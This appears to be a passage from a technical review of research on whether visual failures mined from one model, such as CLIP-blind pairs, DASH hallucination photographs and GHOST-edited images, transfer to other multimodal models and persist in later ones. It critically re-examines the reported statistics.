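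Nine points are too few to estimate a correlation well. The usual 95% interval for a correlation r from n points is

tanh(artanh r ± 1.96/√(n − 3)).

With r = 0.7 and n = 9, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.07 to 0.93. For LLaVA-1.5's correlation of 0.87, it is about 0.49 to 0.97, which excludes a weak relationship, assuming the nine scores are accurate.

But the scores are unstable, because each depends on only 15 pairs. The version of CLIP that takes smaller images passed 8 of the 15 color pairs, while the version that takes larger images passed 3. Across all nine patterns, the correlation between the two versions' scores is about 0.21. It would be strange if LLaVA-1.5 really resembled CLIP much more closely than the two versions of CLIP resemble each other.

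The closed models make the correlation harder to interpret. It was 0.79 for Google's Bard and 0.72 for Gemini, about as high as for InstructBLIP, although neither is known to use CLIP. The researchers suggest that CLIP's limitations affect these systems too. It seems at least as likely that some patterns, such as reading text or judging orientation, were hard for most image models of the time. GPT-4V's correlation was 0.31, but its confidence interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.81, so it isn't clearly different from the others.

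### When CLIP misidentifies an object

A correlation between patterns doesn't show whether two models fail on the same images. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) tested this directly in *African or European Swallow?*. They turned ImageNet into a multiple-choice test, offering the correct label and the three wrong labels that a separate CLIP model scored as most similar to the image. They gave the test to Idefics-1, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, and to the CLIP model whose frozen encoder each one uses. On the images that its CLIP model got wrong, each language model's accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing.

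This is a transfer rate of about 75%. The three models failed on 34% to 40% of all the test images, so the lift is roughly 2. This is better evidence of shared failures than the nine-pattern correlation because it compares the models image by image.

Low accuracy on images that CLIP misclassifies doesn't prove that the shared encoder is responsible. Almost any model would be marked wrong on a blurred or mislabeled photograph. A multimodal model with an unrelated encoder would have been a useful control. Knowing which wrong labels the models chose would also help. A language model that simply adopted CLIP's mistakes would score 0% on these images, not 25%.

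Geigle and colleagues also found many failures that the language models didn't share with CLIP. On nine other sets of images, which tested the models on categories such as plant species and aircraft types, CLIP was consistently more accurate than the language model built on it. The gap was under 10 percentage points for some man-made objects, but 40 to 50 points for breeds of cats and dogs. CLIP identified many of these animals from the same encoder's output, so that output must have contained enough information to identify them.

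### The same encoder with different results

Li and colleagues found the opposite gap on other tasks. They compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5 and two similar systems, Phi-3-V and LLaMA-3-V, which have different language models. All three multimodal models use CLIP's encoder with the same weights. The main test was What'sUp, which has 820 photographs of household objects in different arrangements. They also used the MMVP questions, rewritten as captions so that they would work with CLIP. The figures are the percentages of pairs that each model got right, and chance is 25% throughout.

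| Test | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | Phi-3-V | LLaMA-3-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 1.9 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| On or under | 23.3 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 64.1 |
| In front or behind | 7.8 | 52.9 | 26.5 | 47.1 |
| CLIP-blind pairs (MMVP) | 14.0 | 36.0 | 30.7 | 50.0 |

CLIP's failures on left and right rarely transfer to LLaVA-1.5. CLIP failed on 98.1% of the pairs and LLaVA-1.5 on 6.8%, so even if CLIP also failed on every pair that LLaVA-1.5 did, the transfer rate would be only about 7%.

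On the CLIP-blind pairs, by contrast, CLIP failed on 86% and LLaVA-1.5 on 64%. The transfer rate is therefore between 58% and 74%, depending on how much the two models' failures overlap. For LLaMA-3-V, the best of the three, the range is 42% to 58%. The study is strong evidence that a language model can do better than CLIP's own matching, but a large share of the mined failures still recurred.

CLIP sometimes matched images and captions better than LLaVA-1.5 did. On COCOCounterfactuals, a set of paired images and captions, CLIP scored 87.7% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 57.9%. Li and colleagues note that the benchmark was built with CLIP embeddings, which may have favored CLIP.

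### One summary vector or 576 patch vectors

CLIP's encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel photograph into a 24-by-24 grid of square patches. LLaVA-1.5's language model receives a vector for each of the 576 patches, whereas CLIP matches images to text using only one summary vector for the whole image.

Li and colleagues point out that the search for CLIP-blind pairs also compared only summary vectors. A similarity of 0.95 therefore doesn't show that the language model receives nearly the same input for both images.

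To find out how much the patches matter, Li and colleagues retrained two versions of LLaVA-1.5, adjusting only a small number of added weights. The version with all the patch vectors got 68.9% of the left/right pairs correct, while the version with only the summary vector got 8.7%. The summary-only version also scored below chance on the other three parts of What'sUp. The patch vectors evidently keep information about where things are, most of which the summary vector loses.

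Patch vectors alone weren't enough to repair CLIP, though. Li and colleagues trained a version of CLIP that used patch vectors and information about each patch's position. Its left/right score rose from 1.9% to 22.3%, still slightly below chance. Training CLIP's text encoder on LLaVA-1.5's data, with the image encoder frozen, didn't raise the score, and a stronger text encoder didn't solve the problem either.

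Li and colleagues converted LLaVA-1.5 into an encoder that, like CLIP, produces one vector for an image and compares it with the vector for a caption. The encoder did much better when it received a question along with the image. With questions such as "Is the mug to the left of or to the right of the plate?", it got 95.1% of the left/right pairs correct, and without them it got none. On MMVP, it scored 30.0% with the question and 9.3% without it.

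This makes sense if a single vector can't hold every detail someone might ask about. CLIP has to summarize the photograph without using the caption, while a model that receives the question along with the patches can give more weight to the relevant ones. The experiment also shows that LLaVA-1.5's advantage doesn't come from answering in words, because the converted model compares vectors just as CLIP does.

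The same reasoning suggests a way to improve the mining. Some CLIP-blind pairs probably also have patch vectors that are hard to tell apart, while others have patch vectors that differ clearly. If the encoder causes the failures, language models should fail more often on the first group. Researchers could easily check this with the existing benchmark.

### How scoring changes the comparison

To compare the language models with CLIP, Li and colleagues asked each language model whether the image showed a given caption. They used the probability of the answer "yes", rather than the model's written answer, as its matching score. This makes the comparison fairer because CLIP can't write answers.

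But a model can pass such a test even if its written answers would be wrong. Suppose the caption describes a butterfly with open wings, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the open-winged butterfly and 0.8 for the one with closed wings. It passes because it ranked the images correctly, but if asked about each image separately, it would answer "yes" both times.

LLaVA-1.5 scored above chance on MMVP by this method (36.0%) but not when it chose between written options (25.3%). On What'sUp, switching to written answers raised LLaVA-1.5's score for "in front" and "behind" from 52.9% to 97.1%, but lowered LLaMA-3-V's score for "on" and "under" from 64.1% to 20.4%. LLaVA-1.5 did poorly when the question ended with "Answer on or under", so Li and colleagues chose wordings that worked better.

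The probability of "yes" is a reasonable way to test whether visual information reaches the language model at all, but the written answer shows whether a failure recurs for someone using the system. For LLaVA-1.5, the overall finding about position holds under both scoring methods, although the size of the gap depends on the method.

### Information that the language model doesn't use

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 looked inside the models to find where they lose visual information. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from a model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information in an accessible form.

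Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes on the output of the encoder and on the output of the connector, then compared them with the model's written answers. These are the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5, in percent:

| Task | Probe on encoder | Probe after connector | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1 | 88.0 | 27.3 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
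| Left, right, above or below | 50.2 | 51.0 | 63.0 |

For breeds and species, almost all of the loss comes after the connector. A mistake about a dog's breed could therefore look like a failure of CLIP's encoder even though the encoder had captured the breed. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples of exactly this task and the language model wasn't. But a probe trained the same way on the language model's output reached only 30.0%, so the loss isn't just due to a misinterpreted question.

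Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested image encoders mostly without trained probes. In one task, the model is given a marked point in one photograph and has to find the same point among four candidates in another. To test the encoder alone, they compared the patch vectors at those points and chose the most similar candidate. With CLIP's encoder, this was right 53.2% of the time. A language model connected to the same frozen encoder was right 18.1% of the time, and it did no worse (24.5%) when they replaced the photographs with a blank image. They found large gaps between encoder and language model on all six tasks and with all four encoders.

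Fu and colleagues took these four models from an earlier project, which had trained only the connector and kept the language model frozen. This weakens the comparison, because the language model had never learned to work with images. However, the widely used models Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL generally showed the same kind of gap, even though their makers had trained all the parts to work together. Fu and colleagues also tried adjusting the same number of weights in the encoder, the connector or the language model, using 5,000 examples of each task. Adjusting the language model produced the largest improvement on most tasks.

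They could also still solve the tasks from the image vectors inside the language model, although the signal sometimes dropped sharply in the last layer. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports a similar pattern for segmentation, the task of outlining objects. Information useful for this task builds up over the first two-thirds of the layers and then falls steeply.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) give the most recent estimate of how many errors arise this way. They asked LLaVA-1.6, which uses a CLIP encoder, and Qwen2.5-VL, which uses its own, about the color, material or shape of objects in some 6,000 photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they checked whether the patch vectors still indicated the right answer. For example, if a model called a red traffic light green, they converted the vectors for the traffic light into a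 ranking of words at each layer of the language model and measured how far "red" ranked above other color names. A small classifier then tested whether the evidence for "red" was present, and another classifier checked that the vectors located the traffic light.

By this method, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. The classifiers can also detect evidence that isn't there, so Veikherman and colleagues calculated a lower bound:

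share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − P(no evidence found) / P(no evidence found after adding noise)

Both probabilities refer to images on which the model was wrong. The noise covers the object and hides some of the evidence. The rate at which the classifiers then find nothing is a cautious estimate of the rate when the evidence really is missing. The lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA-1.6 and 61.0% for Qwen2.5-VL, and they depend on noise imitating missing evidence well enough.

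Veikherman and colleagues then increased the language model's attention to the patches that show the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which they had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the supposedly recoverable errors remained.

Work on other tasks and models supports the same conclusion. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that encoders represent the positions of points on a chart well, and that a main source of error is the hand-off from the encoder to the language model. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reports that models in the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families often attend to the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. Highlighting that part improved their accuracy without retraining.

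Better use of the encoder's output can also help with CLIP-blind pairs. Li and colleagues applied a method that compares the language model's predictions with and without the image:

adjusted score = score with image + w × (score with image − score without image)

The weight w controls how strongly the method favors words that the image made more likely. The method raised LLaVA-1.5's score on MMVP from 25.3% to 31.3% without changing the encoder or the model's weights. At least some of LLaVA-1.5's failures on these pairs therefore came from relying too much on what the language model would predict without the image.

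These results don't show that the encoder is good enough. Veikherman and colleagues studied ordinary photographs and a few simple attributes. The search behind MMVP deliberately picked images that CLIP represents almost identically, so the encoder is probably to blame for a larger share of the errors there. The language model can also sometimes make up for a weaker encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) limited how much information each image vector could take in from the rest of the image, and in three CLIP-based models the language model largely recovered the lost performance.

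### Why position gets through and breed often doesn't

Chandhok and colleagues concluded that CLIP's encoder is the main problem for spatial relations, because their probe reached only about 50% on them. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that LLaVA-1.5 can read positions from the same type of encoder. But Chandhok and colleagues' probe received the average of all the patch vectors, which discards the order of the patches and much of the information about which object is on the left.

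LLaVA-1.5's answers support this explanation. It got 63.0% of the spatial questions right, compared with 25.6% for its language model without the image. LLaVA-1.5 gets all its information about the image from the encoder's output, so that output must contain more information about position than the probe detected.

Dog breeds have the opposite problem, because a probe can easily find the breed in the averaged vectors, but the language model has to learn which features go with which name. Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 were about dog breeds, while about 35% were about spatial relations. A model that has learned to tell left from right with cups and plates can probably also do it with dogs and tables, but learning to recognize a Samoyed helps much less with recognizing a Keeshond.

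An experiment by Geigle and colleagues, which used the same image encoder throughout, fits this account. They replaced a quarter of the images used to train a connector with photographs from 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with captions that named the class. Accuracy rose from 53.7% to 58.8% on those classes and fell slightly, from 52.5% to 50.8%, on the other 500. When they instead added questions that asked for the object's name to the later stage of training, accuracy rose to 59.9% on the classes in the training data and 54.9% on the rest.

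## Do failures mined on one multimodal language model recur in another?

Failures mined on one multimodal language model often recur in others, but the rate depends heavily on the search method. Web photographs in which Google's PaliGemma reported an object that was not there fooled three versions of LLaVA-NeXT 22% to 49% of the time. When researchers edited pictures until Qwen2.5-VL made the same mistake, the edited pictures fooled six other models 59% to 72% of the time. They probably transfer better partly because the editing tends to add shapes that resemble the object.

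### How DASH finds misleading photographs

DASH, by Augustin and colleagues, starts from an object's name and searches for photographs in which a model reports that object when it is absent. The photographs come from ReLAION-5B, a web collection too large to run through a multimodal model, so DASH forms queries and retrieves the photographs whose CLIP embeddings are closest to those queries.

DASH forms queries in two ways. In DASH-LLM, a language model writes descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without showing it, such as an empty beach with breaking waves for a surfboard. The method is simple, but it can only cover associations that a language model can put into words, and the descriptions don't depend on which model is being searched.

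DASH-OPT generates pictures and uses them as queries to find real photographs that look similar. It adjusts the input to a fast image generator so that the multimodal model gives "yes" a high probability while an object detector gives the object a low probability. These queries depend on the source model's errors, so they can reveal triggers that nobody would have guessed. DASH doesn't keep the generated pictures themselves as failures.

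From here, both methods work the same way. DASH keeps the retrieved photographs for which the model outputs "yes" and the detector does not find the object. It uses each one as a query to find more, then groups similar photographs into clusters. Augustin and colleagues ran the search on PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT for 380 objects, and found over 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters.

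A cluster is similar to a failure category, but it consists of examples rather than a description. Each cluster has about 50 images, so a failure is unlikely to be due to a quirk of one photograph.

### From PaliGemma to LLaVA-NeXT

Augustin and colleagues tested three versions of LLaVA-NeXT on the images that had made PaliGemma fail. The version with the language model Vicuna failed on 49% of the images from one query method and 43% of those from the other. The version with Mistral failed on 31% and 23%, and the version with Llama on 26% and 22%. Replacing Vicuna with either of the other language models therefore lowered the transfer rate by about 20 percentage points, while changing the query method shifted it by at most 8.

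These three targets have the same type of image encoder, so the differences between them must come from the language model or from how it learned to use the encoder's output. The comparison doesn't explain why PaliGemma's failures transfer to LLaVA-NeXT at all. The two systems have different language models, image encoders (SigLIP in PaliGemma, CLIP in LLaVA-NeXT) and training data.

A general readiness to say "yes" explains some of Vicuna's higher rate, but probably not most of it. Suppose that each model says "yes" when the evidence for an object passes some threshold, and that the evidence follows a normal distribution. We can then estimate what would happen to the Mistral version if its threshold were lower. Using the larger gap between Vicuna and the other two on images that did contain the object, from 81% to 87%, its 31% failure rate would become

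Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.31) + Φ⁻¹(0.87) − Φ⁻¹(0.81)) ≈ 0.40,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same shift would raise its 23% to about 31%. The Vicuna version's actual rates were 49% and 43%, so readiness to say "yes" would account for about half of the difference at most. This is a rough estimate, because the threshold might differ between images with and without the object.

The study also lets us test whether a shared image encoder matters. Two of the target models are from the Prismatic family; one uses SigLIP, as PaliGemma does, and the other uses CLIP. The CLIP version failed more often on PaliGemma's images, the opposite of what we would expect if the shared encoder caused most of the transfer.

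This is evidence against the encoder as the main cause, but the encoder could still have a smaller effect. The CLIP version might report more absent objects overall, so its lift could be lower despite its higher transfer rate. PaliGemma's developers also trained its encoder further, so the weights no longer match those of the SigLIP encoder in the Prismatic model, whereas Geigle and colleagues compared models with exactly the same encoder.

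Some transfer rates were lower. Only 14% to 15% of the images found on the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT fooled the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a multimodal model from Meta.

An average over images also doesn't show how transfer varies between clusters. A target that fails on 25% of the images might fail on every image in a quarter of the clusters, which would mean that some failure categories transfer completely and the others don't transfer at all. Or it might fail on a quarter of the images in every cluster, which would mean that it has a weaker form of all the source's problems. Calculating a transfer rate for each cluster would distinguish the two cases.

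### Editing a picture until the model sees the object

*GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) creates misleading images instead of searching for them. For example, it might alter a photograph of a banana on a plate so that the stem looks a little like the edge of a knife. Several models that had correctly detected no knife then falsely detected one.

The software edits the photograph's CLIP embedding rather than its pixels. It starts from the original embedding c₀ and looks for a nearby embedding c that minimizes

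L(c) = −log p("yes" | Π(c)) + λ₁ cos(c, t) + λ₂ ‖c − c₀‖².

The first term raises the probability that the source model outputs that the object is present. Most of the models don't take CLIP's summary vector as input, so a small network, Π, converts c into vectors like those from the source model's own encoder. In the second term, t is the CLIP embedding of text that describes the object, so this term makes the software less likely to simply add a knife. The third term keeps the result close to the original photograph. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the three terms.

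For most models, the software stops when the probability of "yes" reaches 0.8, and gives up after 100 steps. An image generator that accepts CLIP image embeddings then turns c into a picture, starting from a partly noised copy of the original to preserve the overall scene. The software keeps the picture if the source model outputs "yes" and an object detector doesn't find the object. It makes up to four attempts per photograph for most models, and the process takes about ten seconds on one GPU.

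Yazdan Parast and colleagues tried this on ten everyday objects, such as knives, boats and traffic lights, with 1,000 photographs for each. They left out photographs in which the source model already reported the object. The method succeeded on 29.9% of the remaining photographs for Qwen2.5-VL, 28.1% for LLaVA-1.6 and 32.4% for GLM-4.1V-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

On the 118,000 photographs of MS-COCO, DASH's two query methods found only 57 and 42 images that fooled Qwen2.5-VL. These counts are weak evidence about which method is better, because DASH is meant to search billions of photographs for failures that already exist, and a collection of 118,000 may contain few of them.

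### How often the edited images fool other models

The table shows what percentage of the images that fooled each source model also fooled each target model. Aya is an open model with 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are commercial models.

| Target model | Images made with Qwen2.5-VL | Images made with LLaVA-1.6 | Images made with GLM-4.1V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | – | 52.6 | 63.2 |
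| LLaVA-1.6 | 62.2 | – | 57.1 |
| GLM-4.1V | 72.0 | 50.5 | – |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 65.8 | 49.7 | 69.1 |
| Aya | 71.1 | 54.4 | 67.6 |
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 50.5 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6 | 42.8 | 53.8 |

These rates are far higher than we would expect on the original photographs, at least for the three source models. Yazdan Parast and colleagues started with the same 10,000 photographs for each model and dropped those for which it already answered "yes". They kept 8,786 for LLaVA-1.6, so it wrongly reported the object in at most about 12% of the originals. Even if all 1,214 dropped photographs were among the 2,816 that became successful images for Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.6 would have failed on 43% of the 2,816 before editing, compared with 62.2% afterwards. The true figure before editing is probably much lower.

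We can't do the same calculation for the commercial models, because there are no results for them on the unedited photographs. We also don't know how often each target fails on pictures that the generator has redrawn without the misleading changes. Redrawing alone could blur a detail or add a strange shape, which might explain some of the apparent transfer.

Some of the images may also be mislabeled and actually contain the object. Forty people checked samples of the images and voted that the object was present 13.7% of the time for the Qwen2.5-VL images and 11.0% of the time for the LLaVA-1.6 images. If the object was present in 13.7% of the Qwen2.5-VL images, and GPT-4o correctly said "yes" to all of them, its failure rate on the remaining images would be (66.5 − 13.7)/(100 − 13.7), or about 61%. So wrong labels can explain only a small part of the result.

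A stricter filter made a bigger difference to the number of successes. In a separate run on five of the objects, Yazdan Parast and colleagues rejected an image if any of four detectors found the object. The success rate for Qwen2.5-VL was 22.7%, compared with about 32% for the same five objects in the main experiment. This suggests that over a quarter of the original successes looked enough like the object for at least one other detector to find it.

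Some of the measured transfer may occur because the edited pictures are ambiguous, even if the models share no particular weakness. If an edited toothbrush looks quite a lot like a knife, many image models will call it a knife, and so will some people.

The optimization probably encourages this kind of ambiguity. Every edit is made in CLIP's embedding space and then turned back into a picture, so the software has to change something visible and can't use the tiny pixel changes that often fool only one model. This may also be why LLaVA-1.6 was no easier to fool than the other open targets, even though it uses a CLIP encoder.

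Images from LLaVA-1.6 transferred less to every shared target than images from the other two sources. The cause may be LLaVA-1.6 itself or the translating network. Yazdan Parast and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each model's answers when the model received translated embeddings instead of real images. Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V kept about 76% of their original scores, while LLaVA-1.6 kept 54.5%, so the translation was less accurate for LLaVA-1.6.

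The averages also hide differences between objects, which seem to depend on the target model. GLM-4.1V failed least often on knife and suitcase images, whichever model they came from. Its failure rates on Qwen2.5-VL's images were 52.7% for knives and 58.7% for suitcases, compared with 85.4% for buses. On LLaVA-1.6's images, they were 37.4% for knives and 32.0% for suitcases. LLaVA-1.6 instead failed least often on carrot and bus images from both of the other models. So although most of the edited images seem to mislead many models, each model also seems to have its own strengths and weaknesses.

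### Found photographs and edited images

One pair of models appears in both studies, with the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-1.6) as the source and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as the target. The edited images transferred 49.7% of the time, compared with 14% to 15% for the photographs that DASH found.

The choice of objects could explain some of this gap, since the edited images covered only ten common objects and DASH covered 380. But the methods also differ in ways that should make edited images transfer better. DASH accepts any photograph on which the source model answers "yes", even if "yes" was only slightly more likely than "no". The editing software aims for a probability of "yes" of at least 0.8 with LLaVA-1.6 by adding visual evidence for the object. A photograph from DASH may fool a model because of an association that only that model has learned, such as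 between a type of landscape and an animal that often appears in it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by mining both kinds of images for the same objects, using the same detector and probability threshold, and asking people to rate how much each image resembles the object. If edited images still transferred better at the same level of resemblance, the difference would come from something the models share with each other but not with people.

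For now, edited images are an easy way to produce a hard test for many models, including commercial ones whose internals are private. Found photographs are better evidence about failures in ordinary use, because a user could upload them. A 15% transfer rate on real photographs may therefore matter more in practice than a 50% rate on images that a program edited to be misleading.

### Keeping only images that fool several models

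Researchers can raise the transfer rate by mining several source models and keeping only the inputs that all of them get wrong. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) did this with generated pictures, using Stable Diffusion to draw objects from 113 categories with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. CLIP recognized the object in about 94% of these pictures, so most were easy.

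Zhang and colleagues then kept the pictures that four source models all got wrong. Three were versions of CLIP and the fourth was ResNet50, an older image classifier. Graduate students and 679 online workers checked that the remaining pictures showed the object. The final set has 4,835 pictures.

The table gives accuracies, in percent, for some of the models outside the selection.

| Target model | Ordinary ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D |
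|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 67.7 | 12.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7 | 9.3 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 49.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1 | 72.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 72.0 |

The first three models had to pick the right label from a long list. The last three, which are multimodal language models, chose between only two, so guessing would score 50%. Their smaller drops therefore don't show that they are more robust.

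The wrong option was always the incorrect label that one of the CLIP source models ranked highest, which makes the test unusually informative about shared errors. LLaVA scored 40.5% on pictures with unusual textures and 36.3% on those with unusual materials, so it chose CLIP's mistake more often than the right answer. A model that was only guessing would have scored about 50%. But the prompt appears to have listed the right answer first every time, so a tendency to pick the second option when unsure could also have lowered the scores.

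LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 aren't fully independent targets either, because each uses the image encoder from one of the CLIP source models. The results for ResNet101 and ViT-L/16 are better evidence that the failures extend beyond CLIP. But there are no scores for these two models on the unselected pictures, so we can't tell how much of their drop comes from the selection and how much from the strange scenes.

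Zhang and colleagues provide a cleaner test of how the selection affects accuracy. They made several sets of pictures, varying the number of source models that had to fail on each picture from one to eight, and tested CLIP (ViT-B/16), LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 on each set. Accuracy fell as the number of source models rose, but the decline slowed after four.

Suppose, for example, that every model fails on the same 20 of 1,000 images. Each model also fails on 80 of the other 980, chosen at random and independently of the other models. We mine failures from one or more source models, then test a new model on those images.

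| Source models that must fail | Images kept | Transfer rate to a new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 27% |
| 2 | about 27 | 77% |
| 3 | about 21 | 98% |
| 4 | about 20 | nearly 100% |

The models are the same in every row. The transfer rate rises because each additional source removes failures that only one or two models have, and few of these remain after three or four sources. With four sources, the procedure discards about 280 images that at least one of the four got wrong.

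Losing the model-specific failures suits someone who wants one hard test for many models, but a developer who wants to repair one model needs them, because in this example they make up 80% of its errors. The rate of nearly 100% is also not typical, since a failure mined on one source transfers only 27% of the time here.

The choice of sources also matters. In the example, a failure is either universal or random, but real failures can also be specific to one family of models. Three of ImageNet-D's four sources were versions of CLIP, so the selection could easily have kept weaknesses common in CLIP but rare elsewhere. This may partly explain why MiniGPT-4 still got 72% of the pictures right. Four sources with different encoders and training data would give a better sample of what models in general get wrong.

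Selecting with several models also concentrates labelling errors. If five of the 1,000 images in the example had the wrong label, accurate models would all disagree with those labels, so all five images would be selected. They would make up about 5% of the failures selected with one model but 20% of those selected with four. Zhang and colleagues also applied the selection to real ImageNet photographs and got even lower accuracies, such as 41.4% for LLaVA and 65.2% for MiniGPT-4. Errors in ImageNet's labels may partly explain these lower accuracies.

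DASH-B, the benchmark that Augustin and colleagues built by a similar selection, has 1,341 images without the object and 1,341 with it. Some newer models still make many errors on such images. Wizwand's *Discriminative Hallucination Detection on DASH* (2026), a page that collects benchmark results, lists accuracies of 74.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 68.3% for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL-3.5. If these scores are for DASH-B, answering "yes" every time would score 50%. But a single accuracy figure doesn't separate false reports of absent objects from failures to detect present ones, so we can't convert it into a transfer rate.

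### New images based on one model's errors

Two projects from 2024 came closer to testing whether categories of failure transfer. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* tested GPT-4V on 800 questions about image pairs that CLIP confuses, and it got 204 wrong. GPT-4V then described what seemed to cause the errors in each of eight categories, such as counting and orientation. DALL-E 3 generated new images from these descriptions, and people wrote the questions and answers for them.

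GPT-4V answered 38.3% of the 1,200 new questions correctly, LLaVA-1.5 answered 22.9% and MiniGPT-v2 answered 7.5%. The two weaker models' low scores may not mean that GPT-4V's failures transfer to them, because the results for shape suggest another explanation. GPT-4V had answered all 100 of the original shape questions correctly, so the researchers had it explain invented errors instead of real ones. It still got only 48.7% of the new shape questions right, so the new images and open-ended questions must be hard for reasons unrelated to mined failures.

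A small experiment in the same paper controls for this. The researchers wrote one description of counting errors from three questions that the tested model had got wrong, and another from three that it had got right. They made ten new test items from each description. GPT-4V failed on seven of the items based on real errors and three of the others. LLaVA-1.5 failed on eight and five, and MiniGPT-v2 on nine and seven. All three differences point towards transfer, but with ten items per group, chance could easily have produced the differences for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2.

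The hardest categories also varied by model. GPT-4V did worst on orientation, with 15.3% correct. MiniGPT-v2 scored 12.7% on orientation, well above its own average, and got none of the questions about reading text right.

*AUTOHALLUSION* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether failures are specific to a model. Its software prompts a model to name an object that would be out of place in a scene, such as a cooking pot in an office. It then pastes the object into a picture of the scene and asks whether the object is there and where it is. The idea is that a model that strongly associates offices with other objects will miss the pot.

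Normally, the same model proposes the object and answers the questions. Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and LLaVA-1.5 propose objects for one another. The models usually made more errors with objects they had proposed themselves. Wu and colleagues suggest that an object one model treats as out of place may be less unexpected for another. The comparison is useful because the task is the same apart from which model proposed the object.

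Newer work suggests that a shared type of error can also have different causes inside different models. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied three models that tend to accept a wrong number in the prompt, for example by describing four waterlilies when the picture shows three. In each model, switching off a small set of components reduced the problem by at least 40%, but how those components copied from the prompt differed between models. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tested 29 models on questions about objects across several images, and found distinct failure patterns even in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It didn't replay failures mined on another model, so it is evidence that this type of error persists, but not that the same images keep causing it.

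## Do mined failures persist in larger and later models?

Larger and later models usually make fewer of the mistakes that searches found in earlier ones. In one set of photographs, selected because a 2015-era classifier got them wrong, a newly trained copy of that classifier misclassified 98%, while an image encoder from 2025 misclassified only 7%. Other failures have declined more slowly, and a new search of a later model still finds many errors. Later models also have different training data and methods, so it is often hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from size.

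### ImageNet-A from 2019 to 2025

The photographs come from ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 images that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out those that are easily confused, and downloaded pictures of them from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and other websites. They ran two versions of the classifier ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture, and deleted the picture if either version got any crop right or gave the correct class a confidence above 15%. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed this filter. The researchers also limited how often any one mistake could appear, and picked clear images by hand, including 80 of dragonflies.

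Few of these failures can be due to luck. If ResNet-50 had only narrowly misclassified a photograph, it would probably have got at least one of the ten crops right.

The table shows how later models performed. The first four results are from Hendrycks and colleagues, and the rest are from *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced a family of CLIP-type encoders and compared them with earlier ones.

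| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |
| SigLIP, 0.1 billion parameters | 45.1% |
| SigLIP 2, 0.1 billion | 55.0% |
| Perception Encoder, 0.1 billion | 62.4% |
| Perception Encoder, 0.3 billion | 89.0% |
| Perception Encoder, 1.9 billion | 92.6% |

At first, the failures transferred almost completely. The new ResNet-50, which had the same design as the source models but different weights, still failed on about 98% of the images. So did AlexNet, an older and weaker network. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs of these classes right, so the mined images were far harder than usual. However, Hendrycks and colleagues point to a language dataset on which BERT's errors did not reliably transfer to GPT-1, a weaker model.

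Accuracy rose only a little with larger networks of the same design, from 1.2% for ResNet-18 to 6.1% for ResNet-152. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on about ten times as many images raised its accuracy to 11.4%. Some design changes helped more. DeiT-base, which uses a transformer instead of convolutions, reached 28.2%.

The mined photographs were not much use as training data. When Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of them, it classified less than 2% of the rest correctly. They had noticed some patterns in the mistakes, such as classifiers labeling hummingbird feeders as hummingbirds, but 6,000 examples evidently weren't enough to correct ResNet-50's mistakes in general.

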